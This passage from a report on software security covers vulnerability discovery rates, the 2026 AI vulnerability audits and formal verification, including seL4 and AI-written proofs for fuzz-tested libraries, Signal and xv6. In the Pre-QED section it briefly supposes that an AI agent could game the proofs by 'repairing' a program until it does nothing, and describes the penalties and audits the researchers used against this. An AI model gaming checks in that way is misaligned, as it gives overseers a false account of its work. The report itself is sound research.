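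Rescorla also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which they first appeared in a product. Of the four years he analysed, only 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. He concluded that the data could not exclude a constant rate, but the estimates had wide margins of error, so a slow decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and traced each to the release that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the first release they studied. Developers fixed 55 of the 87 during the first seven release periods, which lasted about six months each, and the other 32 during the next eight. The decline in fixes was statistically significant but slow, and the median lifetime of these 87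 vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had estimated a faster decline that began sooner, but he withdrew that estimate in favour of the larger study.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added nine years of the Firefox browser with 1,630. It found that fewer flaws remained in both projects over time, and that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

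None of this settles the matter, because public reports don't record how many hours people spent searching, a limit Ozment and Schechter acknowledge in their own data. Under the formula, searchers find fewer flaws each year if their effort is steady, but the same number each year if the cumulative effort doubles annually. Rescorla's flat discovery rates and OpenBSD's decline could therefore come from the same kind of pool of flaws.

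These studies also count only flaws that somebody eventually reported. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It was present for nearly all of the 22 years that Shi and colleagues examined but was missing from their count.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

An audit protects against an attacker only if it finds the flaws that the attacker would have found. In Anderson's original example, the defender's year of work has a 1% chance of finding the attacker's flaw. When Rescorla made a similar argument on a mailing list, another participant objected that the bugs he found were very often ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often people independently find the same bugs was an open question that had received too little study.

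Rescorla's own paper offers a rough limit on the yearly chance that someone finds a given remaining flaw. If discoveries in a product decline exponentially, this chance can be calculated from the rate of decline. For flaws introduced in 1999, his fit gives about one in three. For the other years, the decline was too uncertain to give a useful figure. Rescorla treats such estimates as upper limits because the calculation assumes that someone will eventually find every flaw.

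Testers who look in different places find different bugs. Brady and colleagues describe a familiar experience in software companies, where a debugging team improves a program quickly and then finds little more. When the program passes to another tester, "a number of important bugs are often found quite quickly". The first team's lack of new findings reflected its own habits as much as the quality of the program. Brady and colleagues therefore recommend that different testers work in parallel.

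In the formula, *t* should therefore count only hours of searching that could have found the kind of flaw the attacker is looking for. A million hours of fuzzing add almost nothing to *t* for a flaw that a fuzzer cannot trigger. If an attacker uses a new method, the defender's relevant *t* can suddenly fall close to zero, even though neither the code nor the audit record has changed.

### The AI audits of 2026

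AI models provided such a method. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic's security team ran the model in an isolated environment with little or no prompting about how to search.

Anthropic explains that Opus 4.6 reads code much as a human researcher does. It looks at past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody corrected, or works out from a piece of logic which input would break it. It found high-severity flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects that had run fuzzers for years, using millions of hours of processor time.

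Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes thousands of vulnerabilities that the model found in every major operating system and browser. It also found the OpenBSD flaw and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video and audio library that Böhme and Falk had fuzzed when the flaw was about ten years old. The model turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so they could repair their products first.

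*The Invisible Backbone* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) reports that only a year earlier, AI models had been finding vulnerabilities in single and double digits. It adds that Anthropic hired security contractors to validate every flaw that Mythos Preview reported.

These results show that well-searched code still held many serious flaws and that a new kind of searcher could find them. They are weaker evidence about whether few flaws remain. The February audit covered open-source libraries and the April one also covered operating systems and browsers, so the jump from hundreds of flaws to thousands partly reflects a larger target. A better test would be to run one model on a fixed version of the code, double its effort several times and count the new flaws after each doubling. The owner would then fix every flaw found, and a newer model would search the same version with those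 fixes. If the newer model found almost nothing, the owner would have some reason to think that better searchers were no longer finding new flaws.

*What happens to research when AI starts solving problems*, an essay by a Carnegie Mellon professor for Bugcrowd, a company that organises security testing, similarly recommends that researchers measure how much AI reduces an attacker's effort instead of simply counting bugs. It also recommends studying which kinds of bug AI agents miss even after more training. A kind of bug that several models miss would be especially dangerous to an owner who relied on all of them.

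### Exhausting the flaws or refilling the pool

The optimistic argument is that any single version of a program has a finite number of flaws, and once a defender fixes one, no attacker can use it. Defenders can also search before release, with access to the source code and the designers. If most of the remaining flaws are about equally hard to find, Anderson's first calculation applies, and a large shared increase in effort leaves few of them. The slow decline in flaws found in OpenBSD is compatible with this.

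Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, takes a version of this view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026). He expects AI tools that find and patch flaws to become a normal part of software development, which would favour defenders of new software. He says it is impossible to guarantee that code has no vulnerabilities, but thinks these tools could remove all the easily findable flaws from new software and, if they became very good, might make it "essentially vulnerability-free".

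He is less hopeful about older software, much of which has no security team and some of which nobody can patch. He also doubts that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because repairs require more testing and a broader understanding of the system. He lists several unknowns, including how common vulnerabilities are and whether AI can find the subtle ones. In the terms used above, these are the size of *c* and how far the even spread continues.

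The pessimistic argument is that developers keep adding new flaws. They introduced 53 of OpenBSD's 140 flaws during the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, while other developers were removing old ones. Auditors have also had the least time to search new code. Suppose a company adds code at a steady rate for ten years, and its auditors search the whole system evenly and match the attacker's total effort every week. Summing the formula over code of every age shows that nearly half of the flaws the attacker can expect to find are in code less than ten weeks old, which is only 2% of the system. The company could remove that half by searching each change for ten weeks before putting it into service. Few AI companies could wait that long for every update to an inference server, but they might for firmware or a small access-control program.

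New methods have a similar effect on old code, as Mythos Preview showed. The defender's best protection is to get the new method first. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. An owner with early access to a leading model therefore has about half a year to search before an attacker who depends on open-weight models can do the same. This lag helps little against an SL5 attacker, who may have stolen a leading model or secretly built a better one.

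The head start also doesn't help with flaws that the owner finds but doesn't fix. Anderson mentions Adams's finding that IBM repaired mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. He also jokes that his imaginary defender would send Microsoft so many reports that it would start to ignore them. Thousands of AI findings could overwhelm a small open-source project in the same way. Each flaw remains just as useful to an attacker until the maintainers release a fix and users install it.

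When a program changes only through repairs and people keep searching it for flaws, the repairs seem to remove flaws faster than they create new ones. But new search methods have so far found more flaws in every large system they were tried on. The owner of a large system that changes every week would need to put far more effort into searching than attackers do, and be confident that no attacker has a better method, to be extremely confident that the system has no critical vulnerabilities. For a small program that rarely changes, AI agents can supply the hours of searching needed, and the main doubt is whether they all miss the same flaws.

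Two of the remedies Anderson listed in 2001 reduce *c* instead of increasing the defender's hours. If half of the critical flaws are stack overflows, a kind of memory error, a better compiler might remove them all at once and so halve the searching needed to find the rest. Designers can also make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every flaw in it. Anderson did not expect software companies to do this soon, because it would make applications harder to develop and drive away the developers those companies depended on.

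## How a machine-checked proof rules out flaws

Testers and auditors examine only some of the inputs a program could receive, so the rest could still trigger a flaw. A machine-checked proof covers every possible input. Similarly, a few lines of school algebra prove that (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² for every pair of numbers, so nobody has to test the rule on billions of pairs.

### The four ingredients

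The proof starts from a mathematical model of how the machine runs a program. In a simple model, memory is a table with one byte for each address, and a rule defines how each instruction changes the table. For example, "write 7 to address 100" changes only the entry for address 100. This model is the *M* in the general form of a security claim.

Engineers write the specification, *S*, in a formal language, where every symbol has exactly one meaning, so that the rules of logic apply to it.

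The proof is a chain of steps that starts from the model and the program's text and ends with the statement that the program meets its specification. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.

Proofs about real programs are too long and repetitive for people to check reliably, so a small program called the checker, or kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), verifies every step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates the first such checkers to the 1960s and cites Automath (1967) as an early example. Engineers now write proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. The assistant may suggest steps, but the checker must accept each one, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models.

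A flaw in the checker could let a false proof through. AI agents have found such flaws in Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, and Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that users can now recheck a proof with four other kernels besides the official one. One of the four comes with a proof that it never accepts statements that contradict each other. That proof relies on set theory being consistent and on the official kernel, which checked it. But a false proof would now have to get past several separately written programs.

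### A function that copies bytes

The gatekeeper copies the name on each request into a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes, one for each character. If the buffer starts at address *b*, it occupies addresses *b* to *b* + 63. The copying function receives the name and its length *n*, and works like this:

1. Set *i* to 0.
2. If *i* < *n*, write byte number *i* of the name to address *b* + *i*. Otherwise stop.
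3. Add 1 to *i* and go back to step 2.

The proof must show that every write goes to an address from *b* to *b* + 63. This holds only if the name fits, so the proof needs a precondition, a statement that must be true when the function starts. Here the precondition is 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 64.

Engineers don't prove each round of the loop separately. They look for a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches step 2. For this loop, 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* ≤ 64 will do, and the proof has three parts:

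- **At the start,** *i* is 0, so the invariant follows from the precondition.
- **At each write,** *i* < *n* and *n* ≤ 64, so *i* is at most 63. The address *b* + *i* is therefore inside the buffer.
- **After each round,** *i* has grown by 1. Because *i* was a whole number below *n*, the new value is at most *n*, and the invariant still holds.

The invariant is true at the start and each round preserves it, so it is true in every round, and every write is safe. These three arguments cover all of the about 10¹⁵⁴ possible 64-byte names.

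The last argument assumes that writing to the buffer cannot change *n* or *i*, and the model has to guarantee this. The team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel made such a guarantee easier to provide by forbidding its programmers from taking the address of a local variable.

The program that calls the function must satisfy the precondition. If the gatekeeper first rejects every request with *n* > 64, it calls the copying function only when *n* ≤ 64, and this part of the proof is easy. Without that check, the engineer has to prove that no request contains a longer name. This is false, because a request can contain a 65-character name, which makes the function write to *b* + 64, one byte past the end. A false statement has no valid proof, so the engineer can't finish unless somebody adds the check or the engineer assumes that all names are short. The checker would accept that assumption,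 but it would be visible in the theorem.

### From memory safety to confidentiality

Staying inside the buffer is a weak property, since a function that copies nothing also has it, but it is still valuable. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors, which include the overflows in the gatekeeper and vLLM. A proof that a program has no memory errors and never crashes rules out this class of vulnerability, but a gatekeeper with such a proof could still send the weights to anyone who requests them.

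Functional correctness is much stronger. It means that the program meets its specification for every input. For the copying function, the specification would be that the buffer ends up with the first *n* bytes of the name and that no other memory changes. The invariant must now also state that the first *i* bytes are already in place. The engineer also has to add a precondition that the name and the buffer don't overlap in memory, because if they do, an early write can alter a byte that the function has yet to copy.

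A specification can easily be too weak. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) uses sorting as an example. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in increasing order, a function can satisfy it by ignoring its input and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input still lets a function turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input.

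Security properties describe what a whole system prevents. Integrity means a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means it cannot learn data without permission. To state confidentiality precisely, engineers compare two runs of the system that start identical except for the secret. A program without permission to read the secret must observe the same thing in both runs.

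Functional correctness doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Suppose a specification lets the scheduler run any waiting program next. A scheduler that runs program A when a secret bit is 1 and program B when it is 0 always obeys the specification, but anyone who sees which program runs learns the bit. Before it could prove confidentiality, the seL4 team spent one and a half person-years removing such choices from the specification and updating the existing proofs.

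### Proof assistants and automatic solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches automatically for values that satisfy a set of conditions. To check the write in step 2, a tool uses the solver to look for whole numbers with 0 ≤ *i* < *n* ≤ 64 and *i* ≥ 64. None exist, so the write is safe. Without the condition *n* ≤ 64, the solver can return *i* = 64 and *n* = 65, which describes the attack. With tools such as Dafny and Verus, programmers write the preconditions and invariants, and the solver does most of the remaining proof work.

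Solvers save a great deal of labour when they work. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* compares six verified systems and suggests that solvers cut labour by about a factor of five for a specification of the same size, but warns against reading much into so few systems. It also found that solvers could handle only specifications of very limited complexity, and in April 2025 saw almost no chance that they would soon verify anything as complex as seL4. When an automatic proof fails, the engineer often can't tell whether the code, the specification or the method is at fault.

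The two approaches also differ in what the owner has to trust. A proof assistant reduces every step to basic logic, so the owner needs to trust only its checker. An owner who relies on a solver's answer has to trust the tool that translates the program into conditions, and also the whole solver unless it produces a proof that a checker can verify.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to essentials such as memory protection, scheduling and messages between programs. Drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A team in Sydney designed it for verification and in July 2009 completed the first proof of functional correctness for a general-purpose kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they used Isabelle to connect three descriptions of the same system:

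| Description | Content | How it treats the scheduler | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each kernel operation does | Choose any program that is ready to run | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | How the kernel does it | Search the queues in order of priority | 13,000 |
| C program | The code itself | Follow and update pointers in memory | 8,700 |

The team proved that each lower description *refines* the one above it, meaning that the upper one allows everything the lower one can do. The method resembles a loop invariant. The engineers first define when a state of the C program matches a state of the specification. They then show that whenever the C program takes a step from a matching state, the specification allows a step that makes the two match again. So if the two match at the start, they still match after every step the C program takes.

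In the model, user programs can change anything they have access to in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Under the proof's assumptions, no sequence of calls can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, memory-cache handling, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. It therefore covered about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.

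Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C program before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or created vulnerabilities. Earlier, the proof connecting the two specifications had led to about 500 changes, half of them to correct bugs. The bugs included missing checks on user input, the same kind of mistake as the gatekeeper's.

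*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team then extended the proof upwards to security properties and downwards to machine code. Proving integrity, one of these properties, took only 7.4 person-months because they could prove it for the abstract specification and rely on the existing proof to show that it also held for the C program. They estimate that proving it directly on the C program would have taken ten times as long.

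The proof about machine code removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, calls that compiler "likely buggy" and notes that it has hundreds of thousands of lines. The team proved that the compiler's output for seL4 behaves as the C program does, rather than verifying the compiler itself. Part of this proof relies on SMT solvers, so Isabelle's small checker does not check the entire chain.

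According to seL4's page on its proofs, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years, while small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack exercise on an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4. Professional testers were given full control of a Linux system on the helicopter's computer but couldn't break out of it to affect anything else, although they had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. This is some evidence that the proof's assumptions were realistic, though it doesn't prove that the helicopter was secure.

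Each type of processor needs its own proofs, and this work continues. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026, 17 years after the original result.

### The price, and a verified compiler

Klein and colleagues give this breakdown of the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
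| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C program refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proving that the machine code matches the C program | 2 |

Proving functional correctness is usually said to have taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of C. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* objects that people wrote only 165,000 of those lines and that nine of the person-years went into tools that other projects can reuse. That leaves about 19 lines of proof and a little over a quarter of a day per line of C.

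The seL4 team expected a similar kernel to take eight person-years with the same tools, including two for writing it. A standard estimate for writing such a kernel without a proof was four person-years. The team also cites an industry rule of thumb that conventional certification at a high assurance level costs about $1,000 per line. That is nearly three times the per-line cost of seL4's design and correctness proof, and the certification provides weaker assurance.

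CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, dates from 2005 and shows that the method also works for other kinds of software. Its proof, written in Rocq, guarantees that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program does. The proof doesn't protect against flaws in the C program itself, so CompCert would carry the gatekeeper's overflow into the machine code. The proof covers the compiler, so users don't need a new one for each program. It has about 42,000 lines, and published figures for the effort range from three to six person-years. Other compilers can produce faster programs by using aggressive optimisations that nobody has verified.

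### Why every line cost so much

The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in connecting the two specifications. In the scheduler's queues, for example, each entry points to the next and the previous one, and a typical invariant is that these pointers always agree. Any other part of the kernel that writes to memory could damage a queue by accident, so the engineers had to show that every operation preserves the invariant, not just those in the scheduler.

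A kernel with *k* invariants and *m* operations needs about *k* × *m* such arguments. If the kernel doubles in size and both numbers double too, it needs four times as many.

Measurements suggest that the labour of verifying software grows with the square of the amount of code. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 proved statements and found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. Other work on seL4 found that specifications grow in proportion to the code, and labour in proportion to the length of the proof. However, the quadratic result comes from individual statements within projects, not from comparing whole systems of different sizes. A later study of about 200 collections of proofs found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, most of them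 about software.

Splitting a system into independent parts would reduce the effort of proving it correct. If that effort grows with the square of the specification's size *s*, then proving *k* equal parts takes effort proportional to *k* × (*s*/*k*)² = *s*²/*k*, plus the work of proving that they fit together. But designers of a microkernel have already moved everything separable out of the kernel, and in seL4 almost every remaining part depends on almost every other.

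Verification is harder for processors with several cores, because another core can change shared data between any two steps of an operation. The seL4 proofs avoid this difficulty by covering only one core, and the multicore version remains unverified. This is a serious gap for AI infrastructure, because data-centre processors have many cores.

### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. The seL4 team reruns the checker after every change, which shows at once which parts of the proof no longer hold. Repairing them can take anything from days to years:

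| Change to seL4 | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, one day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones, one day to write | Less than a week |
| Single-use permissions for replying to messages, less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several months to write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

Adding permissions for replies took a lot of proof work because the kernel creates and deletes them while it passes messages. The earlier proof relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under tightly controlled conditions. Several invariants became false, so the engineers had to replace them and prove the new ones for the whole kernel. The work of verifying a change therefore depends more on how many invariants it affects than on how many lines of code it adds.

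The proof has also kept growing as the kernel gained features and moved to new processors. By 2022 it had more than a million lines, according to *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022). In return, the developers no longer have to spend time fixing bugs in the verified code.

### Anything the size of Linux

Linux, which runs most data-centre servers, has about 40 million lines of code, 4,000 times as many as seL4. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the quadratic rule, starting from eight person-years for seL4. Verifying Linux would then take 4,000² × 8, or 128 million person-years.

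That figure is probably too high, because much of Linux consists of drivers that have little to do with one another. But even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code, it would be 32,000 person-years. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. If there were 300, they would need more than a century. Linux also changes every day, and someone would have to repair the proofs each time.

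KVM, the part of Linux that several large cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines apart, has about 150,000 lines of code. By the quadratic rule, proving even that much code correct would take 1,800 person-years. Before 2025, an owner could therefore expect proofs only for small components that rarely changed, such as a microkernel, a compiler or a gatekeeper. The main obstacle was human labour, and AI can now do much of that work. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had written about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof for the Signal messaging protocol's software library.

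## Proofs written by AI for existing software

An AI agent can write a proof by trial and error, because the proof checker rejects every invalid attempt. In the second half of 2026, several teams used agents to prove properties of existing software.

### The loop from specification to accepted proof

The details vary between teams, but the work usually follows these steps:

1. **Someone drafts a specification.** An engineer or an agent can write it, or a program can generate it from existing tests. For the gatekeeper, it might be that the program never writes outside its 64-byte buffer.
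2. **People review it.** They check that it says what they want and that the model matches the real machine.
3. **The agent attempts a proof.** It looks for loop invariants and writes the steps.
4. **The checker accepts or rejects the attempt.** After a rejection, the proof assistant shows what remains to be proved, and the agent uses this to revise its attempt.
5. **If the agent stays stuck, someone finds out why.** If the gatekeeper's length check were missing, for example, the agent could offer a 65-character name as a counterexample. If the program fails on that name, the flaw is real. The owner fixes it, and the loop starts again with the new version.

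An agent can also get stuck because the specification is too strict or the proof is too hard for it, so a failed attempt alone doesn't show that a flaw exists.

People control the statements that define what is being proved and leave the rest to AI agents. In the processor proof described in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents needed approval to change the agreed design or specification. They could freely change invariants and intermediate statements, which do not affect what the final theorem claims. The researchers reviewed about 500 lines of the agents' definitions by hand.

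Trying to prove a property can be useful even before any code exists. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers recall working from only a design document to prove that a planned rule for the Monad blockchain would keep accounts able to pay their fees. Within a few weeks, they found a bug in the design.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have an AI formalise one of the company's own programs, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus argue that such a run finds bugs very effectively but doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the proof covers only the AI's own model of the program and its own specification.

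### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Most software has no specification, which makes the first step hard to repeat across hundreds of programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided this problem by using the fuzz tests that many open-source libraries already have. A fuzz test is a small program that passes an arbitrary input to the library and checks for a failure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 such libraries. A fuzzer runs the test on as many inputs as it can, while Claude had to prove that the test passes on every input smaller than 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

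In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler first combines the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The compiler also adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes, because an overflow might otherwise damage data without any visible effect. A tool then takes the machine code, a model of the processor and a model of how Linux runs a program, and automatically generates the entire theorem, which states that the program never crashes. Because the theorem is about the machine code, a compiler bug cannot make the proof wrong for that particular program.

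Claude writes the proof in Rocq. If it finds a bug, it repairs the library, and the tool generates a new theorem about the repaired program for Claude to prove instead. An agent could cheat by "repairing" a program until it does nothing, so the researchers penalised repairs, gave credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and audited every change.

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, the functions where the fuzz tests start. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and a program of 18,000 instructions has about 600,000 lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

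Claude also found hundreds of bugs in libraries that fuzzers had already tested. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured documents. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Software whose only evidence of security is a clean fuzzing record may therefore still contain many bugs.

Some of the theorems cover more than crashes. For example, if a fuzz test checks that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, the proof shows that it always does. OpenNET also describes two cases in which Claude went beyond fuzz tests. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, meets the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. On more than 1.7 million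 random programs, the new interpreter gave the same result as the standard one 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

### One sequence of calls

A fuzz test usually calls a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads a stream of data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The reading function should never return more bytes than remain, but its programmer compared the number of bytes requested with the stream's total length instead of the number remaining.

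The first read starts at position 0, where the remaining length and the total length are the same, so the mistake has no effect. Claude could correctly prove that the test never crashes. If another program opens a 64-byte stream and asks for 40 bytes twice, though, the second read starts at position 40 and continues to position 80, 16 bytes past the end. Any program that uses the library as intended can trigger this flaw, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

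Lim and colleagues propose a more general test that decodes its input into a sequence of calls and allows every sequence that follows the library's rules. A proof about this test would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They had agents write such tests for 29 libraries, then checked the tests by hand and published them as challenges. The proofs will be harder because the agent must reason about sequences of any length and about data that persists from one call to the next.

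The theorems also cover only single-threaded programs that have a fixed memory budget and contain all their library code before they start. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load the standard C library separately, so the machine code they run is different from the code that Claude verified.

The owner must also trust the theorem statements, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the machine it runs on. Anthropic is publishing these components for others to examine, along with the proofs for programs that needed no repairs and the specifications of programs Claude could not prove.

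### Proving that messages stay secret

A program that never crashes can still reveal secrets, and proving that it doesn't is harder than proving that it never crashes. Google DeepMind addressed this harder problem in November 2026 with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that proved properties of software for the messaging service Signal. Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs in Lean.

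EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the target as a small command-line program that uses Signal's library to start a conversation between two people and exchange messages. As in the Anthropic study, the proofs are about machine code, here for 64-bit Arm processors.

The agents proved four properties against attackers with ordinary computers:

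- **Confidentiality:** an attacker cannot read the messages.
- **Authenticity:** an attacker cannot forge them.
- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft of keys, the conversation can become secure again once the two sides have exchanged new ones.

These proofs assume that the underlying cryptographic operations, such as encryption, are as strong as their designers believe. A separate symbolic proof shows that the first key exchange stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer. Symbolic proofs make the stronger assumption that nobody can break the encryption without the key, so this one gives less assurance against real attackers.

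The team tested the method by putting two historical bugs back into copies of the program. In both cases the agents produced a checked proof that the altered program violated one of the security theorems. Such a proof is much better evidence than an agent's failure to find a proof of the theorem. The two results also show that the specification excludes those bugs, but they provide little evidence about whether it would exclude other kinds.

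The project took four weeks, and the agents referred only about 1% of the code to people for closer review. But anyone who relies on the result has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, three times the number of lines of C in seL4. The proofs don't cover the rest of Signal's library or key generation, so an attacker who could predict the keys would not need to break anything the agents verified.

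Published figures for the length of the proofs differ. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives more than three million lines, while the paper gives about 6.5 million. SmartHome Kompass, a German news site, reported more than six million on the day of the announcement. The lower figure may come from an earlier draft or cover only some of the proofs. At 6.5 million lines, there are 250 lines of proof for every line that people must trust.

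### Towards the software that data centres run

Many data-centre servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are much harder to model than those of RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two security companies believe is the first published proof to follow an x86 Linux program from start to finish, including glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The companies began in mid-September, using AI models guided by human experts, and published the first results on 30 October.

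Before reaching its own first instruction, even a very simple program in this setting runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as a similar RISC-V program with the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One reason is that glibc contains functions optimised for particular processors. Its function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the smaller library's has 14 instructions and four jumps.

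The theorem states that every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way. The program may still crash during start-up, although the theorem limits what it can do before then. The theorem assumes a particular processor model and no interference from outside the program. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers a single thread and a program that contains all its library code. The project has shown that agents can handle x86 and glibc, but not yet that they can do so for hundreds of useful programs.

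Galois' *High Voltage* describes a more direct test on data-centre software. The project attempted to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that carry out the WireGuard handshake, in which two machines agree on keys before they exchange encrypted traffic. Operators use WireGuard in private networks and server clusters. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the project.

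Galois and the company Math, Inc. are working on the same code, Galois with established tools in Rocq and Math, Inc. with newer ones in Lean. The goal is to prove that the code is memory-safe and follows the WireGuard protocol. If the teams don't succeed, they will document exactly where the tools or the AI failed. Galois aims to finish in days or weeks, whereas people working at seL4's rate of a quarter to half a working day per line would need about one and a half to three person-years.

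### A kernel with several cores

The seL4 proofs cover only one processor core. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to help verify a kernel that runs on eight cores. The kernel is from xv6, a small operating system that students use to learn how kernels work. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed for verification.

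The steps of several cores can occur in far too many orders to examine one by one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, in which the proof records which core or device owns each piece of memory. While one core owns a piece, no other can change it, so the agent can reason about that core's instructions in sequence. When a core releases a lock, it passes ownership to the next core that takes the lock. A general theorem then shows that the result holds for every ordering.

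The final theorem describes what a user can see. For example, if someone types a command to print "hello world", the only possible output is those words or one of a list of errors. To prove this, the agents had to show that start-up, scheduling, memory protection and the disk driver all work correctly, including after a sudden loss of power. The theorem also shows that a program run in xv6's sandbox, a restricted mode, cannot damage the kernel, whatever instructions the program contains.

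The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it. It also uncovered an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which anyone relying on the proof has to trust. The two researchers still did a lot of the work. They designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as the paper.

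The theorem does not prove confidentiality, meaning that one program can't learn another's data. This property is essential for a machine that holds model weights, and the seL4 team proved it for their kernel. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the kernel keeps making progress, so a kernel that stopped responding would satisfy it. Both the proof and the kernel are much smaller than anything a data centre would need.

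### Lines of proof per line of code

AI-written proofs are much longer than human-written ones. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the human-written proofs for the CompCert compiler at eight times the length of the compiler. The table compares the proof-to-code ratios of CompCert and seL4 with those available for AI projects.

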